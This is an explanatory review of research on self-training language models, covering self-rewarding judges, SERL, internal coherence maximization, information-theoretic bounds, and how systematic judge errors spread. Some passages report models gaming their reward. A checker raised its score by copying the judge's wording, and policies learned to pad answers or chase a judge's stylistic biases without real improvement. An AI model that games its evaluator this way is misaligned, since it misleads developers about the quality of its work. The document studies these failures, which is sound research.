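Yuan and colleagues removed the fixed judge in 2024. Their procedure produced three successive versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They tested the models' writing on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. To test the models' judging, they compared the models' judgments with human rankings.

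| Version | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Pairs ordered as people ordered them | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers only | not reported | 65.1% | not reported |
| First: grading examples added | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| Second: one round of self-training | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| Third: two rounds of self-training | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The judge improved in both rounds of self-training, although neither round added new grading examples. Supporters expect this transfer, but it was small. Self-training contributed 3.0 points of the 16.6-point rise, and the grading examples, which were filtered using people's rankings, contributed the other 13.6. Learning to grade did not improve the writing, since the models trained with and without the grading examples won almost equally often in a direct comparison.

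Self-training did not improve the model's mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues concluded that it mainly helped the model make better use of what it already knew, and they expected the gains to level off eventually.

Meta-Rewarding, which Wu and colleagues introduced later in 2024, also trains the model as a judge by having it judge its own judgments as well as its answers, though the model's scores drifted as training went on. Ou and colleagues tried both methods on Qwen3-8B, a newer and much smaller model, without the initial human examples. Self-rewarding training brought no gain in any of its three rounds. The human examples may have been essential to the original result, but the two experiments also started from very different models.

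### SERL

SERL, short for self-examining reinforcement learning, trains a model as writer and judge at the same time. For each prompt the policy writes four answers, which form six pairs. The same model compares each pair four times. It sees the answers in one order twice and in the reverse order twice, because language models often favour an answer for its position. This produces 24 verdicts, and each answer's reward is its share of the wins:

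$$R_A(G_n) = \frac{\text{comparisons that answer } G_n \text{ wins}}{M \times K}$$

Here $M$ is the number of pairs (six) and $K$ the number of verdicts on each (four). Suppose that of the four letters to Maria, draft B wins 11 of its 12 comparisons, A wins 8, C wins 4 and D wins 1. Their rewards are 0.46, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.04. Training then follows GRPO, which compares each reward with the group's average.

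The judge receives a separate reward for each verdict:

$$R_J = \operatorname{sign}\big(R_A(\text{winner}) - R_A(\text{loser})\big)$$

A verdict earns +1 if the answer it favours also did better overall, −1 if that answer did worse, and 0 if the two did equally well. B lost only to A and did better overall, so the verdict for A earns −1 and the model becomes less likely to repeat it. If most bereaved people would rather receive A, training has discouraged the correct verdict on that pair.

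The consistency reward measures whether the judge's verdicts agree with the majority of its own verdicts. Like the regressions fitted to clinicians' judgments, it removes inconsistency but not errors in how the judge weighs evidence. The average reward rose from 0.45 to 0.6 during training, and at 0.6 about 80 per cent of verdicts match the judge's own overall ranking. Ou and colleagues take this as a sign of reliable judgment, but a judge with a stable bias could score just as high.

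The researchers also guarded against a preference for long answers. A comparison counts only if the winner's length is within 20 per cent of the loser's, and a shorter winner counts for more than a longer one. Draft B would therefore gain nothing from beating the one-line draft D. When the researchers removed this rule, the model's summaries grew to an average of more than 1,000 tokens within a few training steps, compared with about 600 with the rule.

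On general questions, SERL raised Qwen3-8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 52.37 to 59.90 per cent. This version of the win rate adjusts for differences in length. For self-rewarding and Meta-Rewarding, the table gives the best round:

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 52.37% | 55.07% | 3,100 |
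| With self-rewarding | 51.29% | 53.69% | 3,074 |
| With Meta-Rewarding | 54.73% | 55.93% | 3,081 |
| With SERL | 59.90% | 69.88% | 3,017 |
| Qwen3-32B, a model four times as large | 62.16% | 66.47% | 3,034 |

SERL reached only 54.50 per cent without the consistency reward, which suggests that more consistent judging helps the model write better. With the consistency reward alone, the model finished at 51.47 per cent, slightly below its starting score. As in the earlier experiments of Yuan and colleagues, practice at judging did not improve the writing by itself. SERL used no outside judgments, but Alibaba had already trained Qwen3-8B as an assistant, so the model's judgment did not come from pretraining alone.

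One comparison suggests that outside feedback can be worse than none. Ou and colleagues trained another copy of the model to write summaries that shared as much wording as possible with human-written ones. GPT-4o preferred SERL's summaries in 295 of 300 cases and called the other five ties. Overlap in wording is a crude measure, though, and training on it led the model to write summaries about a fifth as long as SERL's.

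A newer method trains the judge on more than its agreement with itself. In *RecurSE* (2026), a judge assesses answers against written rules, and a copy of the same model checks the judge's reasoning against a further set of rules. The judge learns from the checker's score, and the checker is updated to match the judge during training. This worked better than rewarding self-consistency or using a checker that never changed. *RecurSE* first had to stop the checker from copying words from the judge's verdict, which raised the reward without improving the judging.

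### Labels from internal coherence

Wen and colleagues tested more directly whether a model already has judgment after pretraining. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), starts with a model that has had no assistant training. The model labels each claim in a set as true or false without seeing any correct labels. For open-ended work, a claim might be that one of two answers is more helpful and harmless than the other.

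ICM looks for the set of labels $D$ with the highest score:

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

- $x_i$ is a claim and $y_i$ is its label.
- $P_\theta$ is the probability the pretrained model gives to that label after reading all the other claims with their labels. The sum is high when each label is easy to predict from the rest.
- $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as labels that make answer A better than B and also B better than A.
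- $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The researchers usually began with 50.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with claims about which of two actions is more harmless. One pair of claims compares honesty with lying, and another compares writing correct code with cheating on its tests. It is logically consistent to label honesty and correct code as more harmless, but it is also consistent to label lying and cheating as more harmless. The pretrained model can predict the first set of labels more easily because it fits what the model has learned about the word "harmless".

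Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim, or one it has already labelled, and chooses the label that the model finds most probable given the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it tries the consistent combinations and keeps the one with the highest score.
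4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes accepts the change anyway, but less often for large falls and less often as the search goes on.

Because ICM can return to earlier claims, it can correct early mistakes. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, its final accuracy fell only moderately. The researchers then trained Llama models on the finished labels and compared them with models trained on labels from people or answer keys:

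| Task | Trained on ICM's labels | Trained on outside labels |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a solution to a school mathematics problem is correct | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Whether an answer repeats a common misconception (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which of two answers is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The Alpaca result is the most relevant to open-ended work. Each outside label used for training came from one person, while each test label was the majority view of four. ICM was therefore better than a single annotator at predicting what a group would prefer. Its accuracy of 68 per cent still leaves many errors, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

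The model outperformed people on one task, which was to identify the man's post when given one blog post by a man and one by a woman. People were right 60 per cent of the time. With ICM's labels, the model was right about 80 per cent of the time, roughly the same as with correct labels.

Wen and colleagues also built a task on which they expected ICM to fail. In each pair of poems, they counted the one containing the word "sun" as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance. Nothing in pretraining connects a poem's quality with that word, so the most coherent labels reflected some other idea of quality. In the same way, ICM could not discover that Maria dislikes quotations in letters unless something in the prompt suggested it. People still have to describe what they want and check that the model's judgments match.

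Finally, the researchers used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of answers with the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, trained a reward model on those labels, and used the reward model to train an assistant. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained from Anthropic's production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, an earlier summary by the same researchers, reported that an assistant based on the smaller Haiku 3.5 outperformed its human-supervised counterpart.

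### Where the supervision comes from

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theoretical explanation for results like these. They define the coherence of a set of answers $a_1, a_2, \dots$ to questions $s_1, s_2, \dots$ as the logarithm of their joint probability:

$$\log_2 P(a_1 \mid s_1) + \log_2 P(a_2 \mid s_2;\, s_1, a_1) + \dots$$

ICM maximizes a closely related quantity. When a developer has only a few correct labels, many sets of answers fit them, and coherence gives a reason to choose one set over another. Qiu and colleagues prove that choosing by coherence has the best guarantee on worst-case accuracy when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to the process that produces the true answers. A pretrained model is usually the closest approximation available, so in their account the supervision was already in the pretraining.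 The proof assumes the developer has some correct labels. For training with none, they offer a conjecture about when the same reasoning applies.

Their account also implies that if the pretrained model assigns higher probability to wrong answers throughout a subject, the most coherent set of answers there may also be wrong.

### Simpler methods and harder tests

Follow-up experiments suggest that pretrained models do have this knowledge, but that ICM's elaborate search may contribute little. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed pretrained models a few examples with random labels. Such labels cannot teach a model which answers are better, but the examples still show it what the task is. These examples closed 53 to 93 per cent of the performance gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled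 ones. Feeding the model's own predictions back as examples, with contradictions removed, closed 83 to 100 per cent.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found weaknesses in the original ICM results. On TruthfulQA, the rule about which labels could go together came from the answer key, so a model that recognised one false answer could work out others it was unsure about. When they ran ICM on Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75 per cent and then fell to about 46, and a developer without correct labels would not know when to stop the run.

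The advantage of outside labels also grew with more data. With about 2,000 training examples, the simple methods were nearly as accurate as training on correct labels. With about 30,000, training on correct labels improved accuracy by around ten points, while the accuracy of the simple methods mostly stayed the same or collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that large training sets teach a model new things, which methods that only draw out existing knowledge cannot do. They did not test ICM on that much data.

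*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) used messier tasks. It tested a stand-in for ICM that needs less compute, along with several other methods, some of which read a model's internal activity. In one test, the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with a randomly chosen one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, and the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten points. In another, the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning. The methods were also roughly as confident about contested political values as about arithmetic.

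These failures are more worrying than the one with the poems because the model had the right concept, but the method picked out a more prominent one. Similarly, a model meant to judge which letter would comfort Maria might instead sort the letters by polish, and its verdicts would still look coherent.

A small amount of human feedback may help where the model's knowledge is limited. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) studied models that answer on behalf of people with different values. Coherent examples led to better results on new questions than incoherent examples of equal accuracy. For groups that pretraining data rarely represent, human answers to the questions the model was least certain about helped more than human answers to arbitrary questions.

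### When another model does the scoring

Much of the evidence for self-training on open-ended work comes from benchmarks scored by other language models, and critics object that these models favour long answers in a particular style. *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, by Liang, Li and colleagues, gives an example in which a prompt asked for 66 words and a reward model scored a 688-word answer at 0.37 and a 58-word answer at 0.22. Human ratings were 1 for the long answer and 4 for the short one. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the win rate doubled while the average answer more than doubled in length, and they acknowledge that length may have contributed to the higher win rate.

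The length-controlled win rate is meant to address this objection. It uses a regression to estimate how much differences in length affect the verdicts, then predicts the win rate for answers of equal length. SERL's gain on this measure is 7.5 points, about half the 14.8 points it gained without the correction. SERL's answers were slightly shorter on average than the original model's, so greater length cannot explain the improvement.

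The correction does not remove a preference for headings, a confident tone or ornate prose. This matters for SERL because its judge and its final evaluation used similar criteria. For general questions, Ou and colleagues based the judge's prompt on AlpacaEval's own. For stories, GPT-4o assessed the results under the same five criteria that the judge had used in training. Training can raise a policy's scores from language models under those criteria without making its writing more appealing to readers. In one published comparison, GPT-4o praised a SERL story for its vivid language and for avoiding lazy writing, even though the story describes the hero's jaw tightening and, a few lines later, his chest tightening.

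Ou and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o judged the summaries similarly, but two models from the same developer may well favor the same kinds of writing. Yuan and colleagues did compare answers by hand, without knowing which model had written them, and also preferred the later versions. However, they used only 50 prompts and did the rating themselves.

The objection has less force against ICM's results on Alpaca and the blog posts, because Wen and colleagues checked those against human preferences and the bloggers' self-reported gender. Those results show how often a judge is right about a fixed set of answers, but not what happens once a policy is trained to score well with that judge. When the researchers did train an assistant this way, another Claude model's reward model scored the assistant.

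## The case that practice alone repeats a model's errors

Sceptics and supporters agree that the knowledge behind self-training comes from pretraining, but sceptics conclude that practice cannot add to it. *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) argues that a model generating its own training data has no criterion of its own for telling good data from bad. On this view, adding a second model as a checker helps little, because the two tend to settle on answers that both accept but that miss the real goal.

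### Why a closed loop adds no evidence

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, turn this into a proof. Let $X$ stand for whatever makes an answer good, such as what bereaved people want from a letter. Let $Z_t$ be the model after round $t$, and $D_t$ the answers and verdicts it then produces. If nothing else enters the training, $X$ can influence the next model only through the current one:

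$$X \rightarrow Z_t \rightarrow D_t \rightarrow Z_{t+1}$$

The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much knowing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, states that it cannot rise along such a chain:

$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t)$$

The proof is short. The information that the data and the new model jointly contain about $X$ splits in two ways:

$$I(X;D_t) + I(X;Z_{t+1} \mid D_t) = I(X;Z_{t+1}) + I(X;D_t \mid Z_{t+1})$$

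The second term on the left is zero, because the new model adds no information about $X$ beyond the data it came from. The second term on the right cannot be negative, so the new model contains at most as much information about $X$ as the data do. By the same reasoning, the data contain at most as much as the old model. Random sampling makes the letters more varied, but the random draws are unrelated to what mourners want.

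In practice, developers update the existing model instead of building a new one from its answers alone, so $Z_{t+1}$ also depends directly on $Z_t$. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove the same bound for that case in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*. The bound also applies when a frozen copy of the starting model serves as the judge. The copy can restore information about $X$ that later versions have lost, but no version can end up with more than the first one had.

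An outside reference $S$ loosens the bound:

$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t) + I(X;S \mid Z_t)$$

The last term is the information about $X$ that the reference adds to what the model already contains. It would be positive if, for example, a friend of Maria's mentioned that Maria dislikes quotations. The human grading examples that Yuan and colleagues used at the start also belong in this term, so the proof applies only to their later rounds. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and concluded that purely closed loops degrade, but that no practical system needs to be purely closed. They say it is unknown how little outside evidence would be enough.

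The inequality alone does not imply that a closed loop will get worse, since a loop that preserved everything would satisfy it too. Li and colleagues expect decline because real training uses limited samples and approximate updates. In an example from their own work, a judge had to infer from a conversation what a user wanted and decide whether an answer complied. They repeatedly trained the judge on its own earlier verdicts while keeping the answers under review the same. It accepted fewer answers each time and eventually rejected nearly all of them, although each critique looked plausible. They report no figures. The unprotected judge of Dash and colleagues became more lenient instead, so the missing anchor does not determine the direction of the drift.

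### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept the information bound and propose that self-training sharpens a model instead of adding knowledge. Sharpening moves the model towards the answers it already scores highest. The score, or self-reward, can be any number the model computes for its own answers, including a grade it gives as a judge. Their mathematical analysis uses the simplest one, the logarithm of the probability that the original model gives to the whole answer.

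Let $y^\star(x)$ be the most probable answer to prompt $x$ under the original model. (If several tie, it stands for all of them.) A trained model $\hat\pi$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened if

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\big[\hat\pi(y^\star(x) \mid x) \ge 1-\delta\big] \ge 1-\epsilon,$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of prompts. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.2$, for example, the model must give its original favourite at least 80 per cent of the time on at least 90 per cent of prompts. The definition does not require the favourite to be a good answer.

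The solution behind DPO also applies when a self-reward replaces the human one. If the self-reward is the log-probability, training raises each probability under the original model, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a model can write only three letters to Maria: a polished one with probability 0.5, a plain one with 0.3 and a general one with 0.2. With $\beta = 1$, one round squares these probabilities and rescales them to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. A second round, starting from the new model, gives 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. If Maria prefers the plain letter, her chance of getting it has fallen from 30 to 11 per cent, even though the model's average self-reward has risen.

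Sharpening can still be useful because scoring an answer is much easier than finding the best one. A model can easily compute the probability of a given answer, but finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known method is always fast. The model may therefore rarely write the answer to which it assigns the highest probability.

Choosing a model's most probable answer sometimes raises accuracy and sometimes lowers it. Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers per question from seven models on six tasks in mathematics, logic and science, and kept the most probable of them. Compared with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, accuracy rose in 24 of the 42 combinations of model and task and fell in 18, with relative changes between −15 and +127 per cent. All of these questions had answer keys, and a model's confidence could track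 quality better or worse for letters and essays.

Sharpening also depends on how often the model already writes its favourite. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^\star(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

The coefficient is 20 if the favourite turns up once in 20 attempts on every prompt, and a million if it turns up once in a million. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only draws answers from the original model and checks their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows roughly in proportion to this coefficient. Methods that deliberately explore unusual answers can sometimes need fewer samples.

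### What the information argument leaves open

The bound limits the information in a model's parameters, not the quality of its answers. A model that goes from writing the plain letter one time in ten to nine times in ten may contain no new information about mourners, but Maria is far more likely to receive a letter she wants. The higher win rates that Yuan and colleagues reported are therefore compatible with the inequality.

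The inequality also doesn't account for the computation needed to work something out. Mutual information includes any fact that unlimited computation could extract. The product of two large primes contains both primes in this sense, though finding them might take years. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called epiplexity, which is the amount of structure a learner with limited computation can extract from data, as distinct from the randomness it cannot predict. By this measure, computation alone can create learnable information.

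Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on or off according to a simple rule about each cell and its two neighbours. The models had to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. Under one rule, they quickly learned all there was to learn. Under another, they made no progress because the result was effectively random to them. Under a third, they kept improving with more computation. The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, so computation can produce rich structure, trivial structure or what amounts to noise.

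Their best-known example is AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. The rules already determined which moves were good, but only in the sense that unlimited computation could have found them. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) is sceptical about self-improvement in language models, but it also concedes that more computation can improve access to information without exceeding the ceiling.

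These examples show that a closed loop can produce a better model, but they are weaker evidence that self-training would help a model write condolence letters. The rules of chess determine who won each practice game, so AlphaZero had an outside reference throughout. Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner extracts, whether or not that structure is useful for a particular task. A model that practises condolence letters could learn a great deal about which letters its judge rates highly. Whether that practice helps depends on the judge's errors, especially on whether they follow a pattern.

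### Random errors and shared errors

Two hypothetical judges each pick the better answer in 70 per cent of pairs, so they would score equally on a test against human rankings. The first has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong each time it reads a pair, regardless of the pair or its decisions on earlier readings. The second is right 85 per cent of the time on four-fifths of prompts but only 10 per cent of the time on the rest, which might be requests for condolence letters, because there it favours polished answers, as the policy does. Its overall accuracy is therefore 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.70.

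A developer tries to improve both judges by taking the majority of five readings. If each reading is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$M(p) = 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5,$$

where the terms cover three, four and five correct readings. This gives $M(0.7) = 0.837$ for the first judge. For the second, $M(0.85) = 0.973$ and $M(0.10) = 0.009$, so its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.973 + 0.2 × 0.009, or 0.780. A stricter developer might keep only the pairs on which all five readings agree.

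| Accuracy of the verdicts | One reading | Majority of five | Unanimous pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge, all prompts | 70% | 83.7% | 98.6% |
| Second judge, all prompts | 70% | 78.0% | 75.0% |
| Second judge, good four-fifths | 85% | 97.3% | over 99.9% |
| Second judge, bad fifth | 10% | 0.9% | under 0.1% |

With enough readings, the first judge's accuracy approaches 100 per cent and the second's approaches 80. On the condolence pairs, which make up a fifth of the total, repetition raises the second judge's error rate from 90 per cent to more than 99. The stricter filter lowers this judge's overall accuracy from 78 to 75 per cent. Its five readings agree on 59 per cent of the condolence pairs but only 44 per cent of the others, so the filter keeps proportionally more of the wrong verdicts.

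Training on the majority verdicts carries this pattern into the policy. If a share $q$ of the verdicts on some kind of prompt favours the better answer, the DPO loss is smallest when

$$\frac{\pi(\text{better})}{\pi(\text{worse})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{better})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{worse})} \times \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

For simple numbers, take $\beta = 1$ and a policy that has two possible answers to each prompt and at first writes the better one half the time. The judge stays the same throughout, the developer resets the reference model each round, and every round reaches the minimum of the loss. The policy then writes the better answer this often:

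| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge, all prompts | 50% | 83.7% | 96.3% | 99.3% |
| Second judge, all prompts | 50% | 78.0% | 79.9% | 80.0% |
| Second judge, good four-fifths | 50% | 97.3% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Second judge, bad fifth | 50% | 0.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The first policy becomes far more accurate than any single verdict it learned from. Voting speeds this up but is not essential, since the same policy would reach 70, 84 and 93 per cent if trained on single readings. Li and colleagues explain that this happens because independent errors cancel over many updates, while systematic ones accumulate.

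The second policy also improves on average, from 50 to 80 per cent, so a developer who tracked only the average would be pleased. But it used to write good condolence letters half the time and now almost never does. This error is entrenched, because further practice with this judge cannot repair it. The policy has almost stopped producing the better letters that a corrected verdict could reward.

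The calculation treats the two kinds of prompt separately. In a real network they share parameters, so good verdicts on most prompts might also improve the condolence letters, or the preference for polish might spread to other prompts. Real judges also make errors of both kinds. Chen and colleagues expect shared errors to matter more when the same network is both writer and judge. Language models do measurably prefer their own writing. Chen and colleagues' survey also describes a finding that rewards based on a model's confidence disproportionately reinforce its most confident mistakes.

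### Amplification against compounding

Training a model on its own answers may not extend what it can do, even when those answers are checked without error. Strozzi (2026) tested this in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, using tasks whose answers a program can check exactly. Each task shows the model two examples of a text transformation, such as turning full names into initials, and asks for a short program that performs it. An interpreter then runs the program on further examples that the model has not seen. In each round, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters attempted new tasks, and Strozzi retrained it on those of its own programs that passed, without using a larger model.

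Strozzi separates two outcomes by comparing the trained model with what the starting model can do in many attempts. Training amplifies if it makes solutions that were already within reach more frequent. It compounds if the gains accelerate from round to round, or if the trained model exceeds the range that the starting model reaches with a large number of attempts. The measure is pass@K, the share of tasks for which at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds. After two rounds of self-training, the results on two sets of 200 tasks were:

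| | Attempts per task | Before self-training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier tasks | 8 | 46.0% | 53.0% |
| Easier tasks | 64 | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Harder tasks | 8 | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| Harder tasks | 64 | 57.5% | 52.5% |

The trained model scores higher than the starting model with eight attempts per task but lower with 64. The starting model's lead at 64 attempts appeared in all four independent training runs, on both sets of tasks. Across those runs, the average gain at eight attempts shrank from the first round to the second, from 7.2 to 1.9 points on the easier tasks and from 5.1 to 2.8 on the harder ones. Training had made some solutions more common at the expense of others that the model used to find occasionally.

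Ting Wu, Xuefeng Li and Pengfei Liu had already described this pattern in 2024, calling it self-improvement reversal. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of that work, accuracy on the first attempt improved, but answers became less varied and performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem declined. Wang and colleagues also ran a self-training system for 15 rounds and found that accuracy peaked in the fourth.

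Supporters of self-training cite the same comparisons at large numbers of attempts as evidence that pretrained models have unused knowledge, so the two sides disagree less about the data than about how valuable amplification is. Supporters can also point to a result in Strozzi's experiment. A second copy of the model, trained to predict which programs would generalise, chose correctly in about 92 per cent of cases where the candidates disagreed, compared with 53 per cent for the simple selection rule. This shows that the copy could learn to recognise good programs, though it learned from the interpreter's results.

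It is uncertain how far this extends to open-ended work. The experiment used one small model, one narrow domain and two rounds of training. Strozzi also suggests that the exact checker may prevent compounding, because it rewards only programs the model can already write and does not reward exploration. Models trained with ProRL, which runs reinforcement learning for much longer, reportedly solved problems that the starting model never solved.

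Someone who wants one letter to Maria benefits from a higher chance of a good first draft, and losing the sixty-fourth draft matters little. The loss matters more to a novelist who asks for ten different openings, or to a developer who needs varied drafts to form the next round's preference pairs. Strozzi's verdicts were also always correct for the examples tested. A model judging its own letters would undergo the same narrowing and also be subject to any errors in its own verdicts.

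### Gains that appear without training

After training, a model may seem to have learned to solve some problems that it solved only by chance. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by testing Qwen3-8B twice, with no training in between, on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model had 128 attempts at each problem in each test. It never solved 25 of the problems in the first test, but it solved seven of those at least once in the second. Under a common rule for counting new abilities, those seven problems, 28 per cent of the 25, would count as newly learned even though the model had not changed.

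All seven false gains were single successes in 128 attempts, so requiring two successes removed them all in that comparison. But the stricter rule still produced a false gain in 5.8 per cent of cases when Xu and colleagues applied it to all 110 ordered pairs of their eleven evaluations of the untrained model. They replaced it with a statistical test of each problem against all eleven evaluations together, or 1,408 attempts per problem. When they held out each evaluation in turn and treated it as a trained model, this test found no gains.

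They then trained copies of the model on mathematics problems for three rounds. Some copies learned from their own solutions, selected by majority vote or by an answer key, and others used the majority vote as a reward in reinforcement learning. For comparison, other copies learned from solutions by a stronger outside model, gpt-oss-120b. Among the 22 competition problems the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts, self-training improved zero to two per run, while learning from the outside model improved eight to eleven. On the ten problems the untrained model had never solved, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

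The answer key ensured that the final answers in the training data were correct, yet the model still made almost no progress on problems it rarely solved. The key could check the model's final answers but could not provide solutions the model had not written. The outside model's solutions were new as well as correct, so the comparison does not show what better feedback alone would achieve.

Self-training also made models less reliable on some problems they could already solve. Xu and colleagues tested this with 1,163 problems near the limit of the model's ability, where gains and losses would be easy to see. After training on solutions selected by the answer key, the model no longer reliably solved 106 problems it had solved before, compared with 88 after training on solutions selected by majority vote. Repeated tests of an untrained model typically produced eight such losses. Average accuracy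 still rose by 5.6 points in the run with 106 losses. The study covers only one model family, short training and mathematics, and its borderline problems exaggerate how much a model would forget on ordinary ones.

A developer could run a similar control on open-ended work by having a judge compare two batches of letters from the same unchanged model. Any difference between their scores would show how much scores vary by chance. But the control would not detect a shared error, because an unchanged model does not drift towards the kind of letter its judge overrates.

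## The case that the source of feedback decides

On a third view, the quality of the feedback matters more than whether a model practises alone. Feedback improves judgment if it is valid, timely and clear, but feedback from any source can lack these qualities. A model's own verdicts might be good enough to train it on summaries but not on condolence letters. Ratings from people can contain evidence that the model lacks, but they can also reward the wrong thing.

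### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei set out a version of this view in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve but is quick to check. Others, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much work to check as to do. Some are harder to check. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits people.

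Verifier's law states that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei lists five properties that make training easier:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: a developer can check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely.
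5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem from worst to best.

When a task has these properties, a network can go through many updates, each based on a lot of information. As evidence, Wei points out that AI has solved most benchmarks so far, and that nearly all popular benchmarks have the first four properties. But he notes that a benchmark without them would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore show little about how fast AI improves at tasks that are hard to check.

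People can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance. Once a developer has written thorough test cases for a programming problem, checking each new program takes almost no effort. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. A list of famous Dutch footballers would be enough to check many answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but not all of them.

Open-ended tasks often lack the first property, objective truth. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that where people irreducibly disagree, no checker that always gives the same verdict on the same answer can be perfectly accurate. Suppose 70 of 100 bereaved people prefer a plain letter and 30 prefer a polished one. Such a checker is wrong for at least 30 of them, whichever letter it favours. Training can still work with an imperfect checker, because random errors cancel over many verdicts.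 Describing the letter's reader in the prompt would also remove some of the disagreement.

### Conditions for models and for people

Wei's five properties overlap with the conditions under which people learn good judgment, but each list has items that the other lacks:

| Verifier's law | Learning by people | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Unequivocal feedback | Closely |
| Speed | Rapid feedback | Closely, though people can also learn from results that take a day, as weather forecasters do |
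| Scale | Prolonged practice | Partly: both provide many trials, but people usually take them one at a time |
| Low noise | Accurate feedback | Closely |
| Continuous reward | None | People can learn from plain successes and failures |
| None, though the law covers only tasks that are possible to solve | Valid cues, which let a person predict what will turn out well | Partly |
| None | A match between the setting in which people learn and the setting in which they use what they learned | No counterpart |
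| None | Information about how the cues relate to outcomes | No counterpart |

Valid cues need a separate row because a task can have the first four of Wei's properties and still be impossible to learn, as with predicting where a roulette ball will land. The law avoids this problem because it covers only solvable tasks, but it may be unclear whether an open-ended task is solvable. If nothing in the prompt indicates that Maria dislikes quotations, no amount of accurate feedback on letters to other people will reveal it.

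The match between the settings of practice and use matters less for the problems Wei uses as his best examples. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes and tests solutions, can look for the smallest hexagon that holds eleven smaller ones. It only has to solve that one problem, so it practises on the same problem it is meant to solve. A model trained on letters, however, has to write well for people who did not appear in its training.

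A score also doesn't show what was wrong with an answer. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, notes that feedback must specify the dimensions behind an overall judgment before anyone can act on it.

### Comparing sources of feedback

*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) tested whether outside feedback is better than a model's own. Thirteen models took turns as student and teacher on competition mathematics, programming, linguistics problems and abstract puzzles. After an attempt, the student received written comments from a teacher, wrote comments for itself, or simply tried again. Writing its own comments helped the student little more than simply trying again, while comments from the strongest teachers helped much more. Students also differed in how well they used comments. All of these tasks have right answers, and the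 students were not trained further, so the results may not carry over to training on open-ended work.

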